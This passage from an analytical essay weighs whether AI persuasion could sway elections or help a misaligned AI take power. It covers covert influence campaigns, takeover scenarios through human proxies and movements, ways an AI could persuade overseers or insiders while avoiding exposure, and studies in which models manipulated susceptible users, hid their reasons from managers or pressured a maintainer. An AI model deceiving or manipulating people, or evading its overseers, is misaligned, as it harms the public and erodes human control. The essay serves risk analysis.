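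Doubling the number of people who talk to the AI increases its total effect as much as doubling its persuasiveness, and there is far more room to increase the number of people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Ben Tappin, a member of their team, which finds that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer.

Opponents can use the same tools. If a rival's AI reached 1.5 percent of the population and was equally persuasive, the net shift would fall from 0.26 points to about 0.06. In the Canadian and Polish election experiments, models for opposing candidates moved people by about the same amount in opposite directions. But each person talked with only one model, so the experiments don't show what happens when both sides reach the same voter. Opposing efforts cancel out only if both sides have equal access and reach. Hackenburg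 and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns had the same models, the companies that build them would gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

Distrust of bots could reduce the number of people who reply. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a human campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them on behalf of a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue. It reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI, though people may react differently to a real text. Convos' co-founder Andrew Missey says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people are more willing to reply when they know they are texting an AI, but he calls this evidence anecdotal and he is selling the product. In experiments, labeling an AI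 as AI has barely changed how far it moves people who are already talking to it, but those experiments couldn't show whether a label stops people from starting a conversation.

Platforms can also keep messages from reaching people. iPhones can now filter unwanted texts out of the main inbox, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect more services to check who is contacting their users. The law is a weaker barrier. California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the sender is a virtual assistant, but CBS News reports that most states require no disclosure.

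### Chatbots people already use

An AI that people choose to consult has none of these recruitment problems. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If 30 percent of a population used such a chatbot and it moved each user by one point (both figures are invented), the average shift across the population would be 0.30 points, slightly more than in the example above, where the AI was far more persuasive.

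There is some evidence that ordinary chatbots influence political views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies: a 2024 paper by Yujin Potter and colleagues on the political leanings of language models and their influence on voters, and a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots not prompted to persuade. The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues found that models commonly argue for a course of action when people only want advice. But an attempt to persuade may not change anyone's opinion, and one-off studies can't show how much a chatbot influences someone who uses it every day.

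A chatbot's mistakes can also influence voters. In the article that KSL carried, Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, told the Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate because Donald Trump had endorsed him, which was false.

A chatbot's net effect depends on what people would have read or heard instead. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which talking to an AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax instead of reading a slanted article might end up better informed, even if the chatbot is slanted too. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form attachments to them, though their own experiments tested only one conversation per person.

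### Covert campaigns

Governments and propagandists have also used AI models to influence the public, and the companies that make the models report some of the cases they find. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in scams and hacking. The company found that these groups mostly added AI to methods they already used. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations.

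OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a later case, a network of Chinese origin that opposed building data centres in the United States. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another, in which Russian accounts promoted a self-described expert institute based in Israel.

The reports measure how far such material spreads, which is closer to Chen and colleagues' first step than to their second. OpenAI gave one network, which posted about technology and tariffs, the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far an operation spreads beyond where it began. The network had posted on one platform, and OpenAI found no sign that its posts had spread further. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes engagement with some posts mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them, not to the AI-written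 text.

These cases are a poor sample of all covert campaigns. OpenAI can catch only people who use its own models, and the most careful operators may use models they can download and run themselves. The company also has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. Most of the operations it describes produced posts and articles, which persuade less than conversations do. That may be changing. Hackenburg and colleagues say covert operations now also use AI to chat with members of the public, citing Anthropic's September 2026 threat report among other sources. Nobody outside those operations has measured whether the people they talked to changed their minds.

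## Could an AI turn persuasion into a movement that helps it take power?

People ran the covert campaigns that AI companies have caught so far, using AI models as tools. Writers on AI risk worry about a different case, in which a misaligned AI picks the goal itself and wins people over to reach it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six skills that would help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, hacking, strategic planning, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. The AI could use social manipulation to escape its developers' control, gain supporters and get people to do what it wants. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI becomes able to improve itself and may acquire all six skills. It then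 plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

Persuasion would help this AI mostly during the secret phase, while it still depends on people. Bostrom counts a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. The models that beat champion debaters in text chats are far from meeting that standard, because they outdid one person at a time, while the rest of civilization includes every political party, newspaper and rival AI.

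The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Davis points out that brains grew enormously before humans appeared without giving any animal that kind of power. A superintelligent machine might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, presumably much cleverer but not in charge. The objection has some force for persuasion, which also depends on the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication in which there are hard limits to how persuadable people are, and near those limits extra intelligence would help a persuader little.

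### Versions that need less intelligence

Later writers did not assume an all-powerful machine. In *Persuasion Tools*, a blog post labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve as well. He expected society to get worse at working out what is true, though not drastically worse. In the subtitle, he asks whether this could amount to a takeover by AI without general intelligence or agency. This might happen if a political or religious group used the tools on its own members, who then became more devoted and recruited others. People would still hold the power, so it isn't a takeover in the sense of an AI gaining power that people can't take back. But a society that reasons badly would also be slower to notice a dangerous AI.

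In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside emphasise lasting relationships because they fear that a chatbot could use the trust it builds to steer someone's politics. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its developers report that a session averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine for text messages between people. Burtell and Woodside also give reasons for doubt. An AI has no body and no first-hand experience, people may distrust it, and it is unclear whether people conform to an AI's opinions in private as they do to those of other people.

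A slow change in human values might be enough. A forum post titled *partial value takeover without world takeover* proposes that AI systems with unusual values could bring this about through persuasion and culture, without seizing power. The change could still be permanent, because people whose values had changed wouldn't want to change them back. Experiments built around one conversation provide little evidence for or against this scenario.

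The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes the bolder claim that an AI slightly more persuasive than gifted people could take over a country through human proxies. Lenin and Napoleon Bonaparte gained that much power, so it is possible. An AI could back many ambitious people at once and focus on those who made progress. The obvious first target would be the head of an AI company, because software written with the company's models runs almost everywhere.

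Lenin and Bonaparte are weaker evidence than they seem, since the essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. A commenter also asks what the AI would do with its new influence if it still needed people to run factories and power stations. Another replies that it would convince everyone that AI is safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace human workers, and only then take over. On this account, the AI would use persuasion to gain other kinds of power and would have to stay persuasive until it had them.

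### Why sceptics doubt it

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are much harder to fool than the usual stories about propaganda suggest. Jones and Bergen place his work in a long debate over whether people are gullible or canny. Those who think people are canny argue that they rarely adopt false beliefs, and that the ones they do adopt mostly make little practical difference to their lives. Someone might agree with a chatbot about a tariff because nothing depends on it, but become careful when the chatbot asks for a password. A takeover would depend on changing beliefs that people are careful about.

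Related election research also supports the sceptics. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman, who had run the Miami canvassing experiment, combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, largely because the internet already holds far more misinformation than people want to read. If demand limits how much misinformation people read, producing it more cheaply would have little effect.

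Jones and Bergen cite the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the possibility that language models won't matter much in politics or advertising. One reason is that models may not improve on the best messages people already write. That claim has been harder to defend since the 2026 contest with expert humans. The other reason is that the effects may cancel out if both sides use AI, which still stands where both sides have similar access.

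Believers in the risk can answer that most of this evidence concerns leaflets, advertisements and posts, that conversations are more persuasive, and that hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots. These points are fair, but the sceptics' point about demand applies to conversations too, since someone who uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet hasn't asked to discuss politics with it.

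The essay on proxies reports a broader objection, that there is "an efficient market for power". If there were an easy way to gain power, somebody would already be using it, and when a new one appears, people notice and push back. Human targets adapt on their own, whereas a software flaw stays open until someone repairs it. The essay answers that revolutions happen anyway, particularly in troubled times, and that an AI could wait years for its chance, as Lenin did. The objection is probably right about ordinary times and the reply about extraordinary ones, so the disagreement is partly about how turbulent the arrival of powerful AI will be.

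### What a movement needs besides agreement

Even if an AI could change a great many opinions, it wouldn't yet have a movement. Experiments have covered the other requirements very unevenly.

| Requirement | Nearest experiments | How far they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed opinions | Many, mostly with paid volunteers | Well tested |
| Repeated contact | Four weeks of judging news headlines with an AI's help | Came near, but the study measured skill, not loyalty to a cause |
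| Identity and loyalty | None | Not touched |
| Costly or risky action | Petitions, gifts from a £1 bonus | Came near, at very low cost |
| Coordination among followers | None | Not touched |
| Surviving exposure | Showing people a chatbot's secret instructions; debriefing people whom an AI had misled | Came near, with people who had no stake in the cause |
| Surviving rivals | Chatbots for opposing candidates | Came near, but each voter met only one side |

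In a 1986 paper, the sociologist Doug McAdam studied what separates people who agree with a cause from people who take risks for it. He looked at Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that brought hundreds of students, mostly white northerners, to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers as the project began. McAdam compared 720 people who went with 239 who applied and then withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went belonged to more organizations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other volunteers.

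McAdam couldn't assign anyone to have friends in the project, so the ties may partly reflect stronger initial commitment. But if the pattern is general, an AI that only changed opinions would get people to sign up, and many of them would then not take part.

An AI might try to take the place of a friend who would join the movement with you. Some people do become deeply attached to companion chatbots, but that doesn't mean they would risk arrest for one. An AI could notice if you didn't turn up, but it couldn't share the danger as a friend who travels to Mississippi with you does. It might do better to introduce sympathisers to one another. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines five fairly ordinary people with different skills who work together because they all trust the same AI. This seems more plausible than a crowd that loves a chatbot, and it fits McAdam's findings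 better, but nobody has run an experiment on anything like it.

Average opinion is also a poor guide to whether people will act together. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 in which each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone riots. If the person who needed one other needs two instead, the average requirement barely changes, from 49.5 to 49.51, but only the first person riots.

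So a persuader could shift a whole population's views by several points without starting a movement, yet start a large one by persuading a single person in the right position. An AI could also pretend to be the missing participant. If the second crowd believes one fake rioter is real, the people who riot only after seeing two others do so will join in, and the riot will again spread to everyone. *Artificial Influence* warns that AI could fake popular support cheaply by impersonating large numbers of people. That works better on a forum than on a street, and people may stop believing in online crowds once they know how easily software can fake them.

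The closest an AI has come to building alliances was in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies. Cicero, a system Meta built in 2022, placed first in an eight-game online tournament with 21 people, who learned only afterwards that one of the players was a machine. It had to win cooperation from its rivals, which models in the persuasion experiments never have to do. But games also reward other skills, such as planning moves, and Jones and Bergen note that this makes persuasion hard to isolate. The players had also come to negotiate, and they risked only losing a game.

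Exposing an AI's deception may affect a movement differently from a study participant. In experiments, people who learned of a chatbot's hidden instructions changed their views only half as much, and people told that an AI had misled them largely dropped the new belief. But they had spent only a few minutes on the subject. Members who had lost friends or money over a cause might defend it instead, or might feel betrayed and leave together. History has examples of both, and no experiment has tested which to expect.

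### Moving many people for a long time

An AI could try to gain power by building a movement large enough to win elections or change laws. It would have to keep its supporters for years. One-off conversations are a bad way to do that, because most of their effect on policy opinions fades within months and few strangers reply to a campaign's chatbot. A popular assistant would avoid both problems if it could raise the subject again whenever people came to it for something else. How people would react to that is unknown.

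However, a movement doesn't have to persuade the average citizen. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI got extra signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause. Nazi radio propaganda seems to have worked similarly. A 2015 study by Maja Adena and colleagues compared German districts with good and poor radio reception in the 1930s. Nazi broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, and had the opposite effect where there had been little. Radio helped the Nazis enrol party members while they were consolidating their dictatorship, and encouraged people to denounce Jews once their rule was established.

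These acts demanded far more of people than signing a petition does. But the government rewarded them and could punish anyone who objected, so the radio's own contribution was smaller than the horror of the outcome might suggest. The broadcasts also backfired in some places, which supports the sceptics. People who fear AI persuasion can reply that a persuader doesn't need those places if it can find the ones where its message won't backfire.

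An AI that builds a movement by finding people who already sympathise with its cause is limited in what it can recruit for. It could hardly build one around a goal that nobody else values, because ordinary causes would be much more attractive. An AI that can only strengthen what people already want seems more suited to helping existing causes than to taking power for itself. This is probably the sceptics' best reply to worries about mass persuasion.

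An AI could back an existing cause that happens to serve it. Many people already want more data centres and less regulation of AI, for honest reasons, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* names both as policies that could help an AI gain power. The AI would never need to mention its own goal. Its campaign would be hard to detect because it would look much like human lobbying. It would also be hard to tell whether the campaign had changed the result, since the human lobby might have won anyway.

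At some point, though, the AI would have to steer the movement toward a goal its members hadn't intended. Movements are hard to steer even for people who share their aims. Burtell and Woodside note that Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but readers responded by demanding safer food. An AI that members trusted for advice would have a better chance of steering them than one that was just another voice in the movement, but it would also draw more scrutiny from members who disagreed with it.

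### Reaching the few people who matter

An AI could instead focus on persuading a few people, such as officials who control weapons or staff who oversee AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a very persuasive AI would have the most influence where power is heavily concentrated, because it would have fewer people to win over.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, examine the danger of AI persuading individual decision-makers and leave mass persuasion to social scientists. Their examples include a chief executive who relaxes safety standards under pressure and a research director who drops a promising safety project. They estimate the risk by multiplying three things: how often such a decision comes up, the chance that it goes wrong, and the harm if it does. Persuasion can be the cause only if the person discusses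 the matter with an AI, the AI tries to mislead them, the attempt works, and the organization carries out the decision.

Suppose that a company makes 1,000 such decisions a year and that staff discuss half of them with an AI. The AI tries to mislead them 1 percent of the time and succeeds one time in ten, and colleagues let a fifth of the resulting bad decisions through. All these figures are invented. The yearly number of harmful decisions is then

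$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

or one every ten years. Persuasion experiments bear on only one of these factors, the one in ten. Doubling it would double the risk, but so would an AI that tried twice as often, or colleagues who caught fewer mistakes. Levy and colleagues add that a bad argument can reduce the risk, by making the person more suspicious.

Eight researchers who study loss of control or related subjects also judged five scenarios. The median researcher found four of the five realistic or very realistic. They disagreed widely over which was most dangerous, and almost every scenario was ranked first by at least one researcher and last by another. Those with low estimates stressed obstacles, such as getting past software that watches for manipulation, while those with high estimates tended to assume that the AI had already overcome them. Eight people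 chosen for their interest in the problem can't tell us how large it is, but even these specialists didn't agree on how well persuasion would work on an overseer.

Existing experiments can't show how easily an AI could persuade an overseer, because they report average effects on volunteers with nothing at stake. An overseer could lose their job, can consult colleagues and usually knows a good deal about the subject. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but they were still members of the public, not specialists defending their own work.

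An average effect also doesn't show how many people an AI could recruit. Suppose 1,000 employees vary in their willingness to bend a rule for an AI, their willingness follows a bell curve, and only those more than three standard deviations above the average would do it. About 1.3 people qualify. If an AI shifts everyone up by half a standard deviation, the number rises to about 6.2. The typical employee is still far from willing to bend the rule, but more than four times as many people would. The real curve might have a different shape, and the AI might fail to persuade the people near the threshold, so the example shows only that the average effect isn't enough to tell us how many people would help.

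The insiders most sympathetic to an AI may need no deliberate persuasion. In 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. After many conversations he became convinced that the model was sentient, although nobody at Google had meant it to persuade him, and he went public after his supervisor dismissed the claim. The case gives some support to both sides of the question, since a model much weaker than today's won over the person assigned to examine it. But the model gained nothing, because Lemoine couldn't act on his belief alone and Google put him on leave.

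An organization's rules therefore matter as much as the persuader's skill. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading any one of three managers. If a single manager can grant what it wants, its chance of success is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49 percent. If all three must agree, it is $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent. These figures assume the managers decide independently, which they might not. Managers who rely on the same AI for advice could easily make the same mistake, and a manager who has been won over may argue the AI's case to the others better than the AI could.

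Every approach also risks giving the plan away, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out. Let $p$ be the chance that one approach succeeds and $q$ the chance that it exposes the AI and ends the attempt. If neither happens, the AI tries someone else. Its chance of succeeding before it is exposed is

$$p + (1-p-q)\,p + (1-p-q)^2\,p + \dots = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

With $p$ at 1 percent and $q$ at 5 percent, that chance is one in six, however many people the AI is prepared to approach. If exposure had no consequences, a hundred approaches would give it a 63 percent chance. The essay's idea of backing many human proxies at once relies on something like the second figure. So the AI's chances depend heavily on whether organizations react when a person reports that an AI tried to manipulate them.

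The sceptics' best argument is that well-placed people are the most likely to recognise an odd request, and that important decisions seldom rest on one person. The opposing argument is that the request needn't be odd. People seldom notice when a chatbot's facts are wrong or its recommendations slanted, and an overseer would receive a misleading summary of a test result as part of ordinary work. The second argument seems stronger wherever staff already depend on an AI to tell them what happened.

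### An AI with its own purpose

In nearly all the experiments, people told the AI what to argue for, so the results measure its ability to persuade. Jones and Bergen distinguish this ability from a model's tendency to mislead people. An AI that could persuade anyone would not pose this kind of takeover risk if it only ever did so openly and on request.

Training experiments provide some evidence on whether models tend to manipulate people. In a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues that Jones and Bergen review, researchers rewarded models for approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users and behave properly with the rest, even when only 2 percent were susceptible. In one task, a model playing a therapist manipulated vulnerable users 95 percent of the time and others 2 percent of the time, without being told to. More safety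 training helped little, and some countermeasures made the manipulation subtler.

The goal of these models was approval, not power, and the users were simulated. But a persuader looking for a few cooperative insiders would need the same ability to tell who will go along. Other tests of behaviour gave mixed results. In a simulated trading firm, GPT-4 usually acted on an illegal tip, and when its managers then asked why, it hid its reasons more than 80 percent of the time. In a set of text adventure games, the same model behaved less ruthlessly than a player choosing at random.

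At least one case occurred outside a simulation. According to Levy and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent under test had, without being prompted, pressed a software maintainer to accept a harmful change, and that the maintainer had refused.

Sceptics can point out that persuading in secret is harder than persuading on instruction. The bookshop chatbot lost about half its influence when it had to hide its purpose. The most effective models in the British experiments learned from researchers' measurements of which earlier conversations had changed people's opinions. A lone AI would have no such record if it couldn't see whether its earlier attempts had worked. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories also suggest that training can make a model unwilling to mislead people.

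However, a misaligned AI could have advantages that no experiment has given a persuader. It might work beside the same people for a year, know what worries them, and be the first source they turn to when something looks wrong. The experiments set a topic and a time limit, whereas this AI would choose its own moment and could give honest advice hundreds of times before the one occasion when misleading someone was worth the risk.
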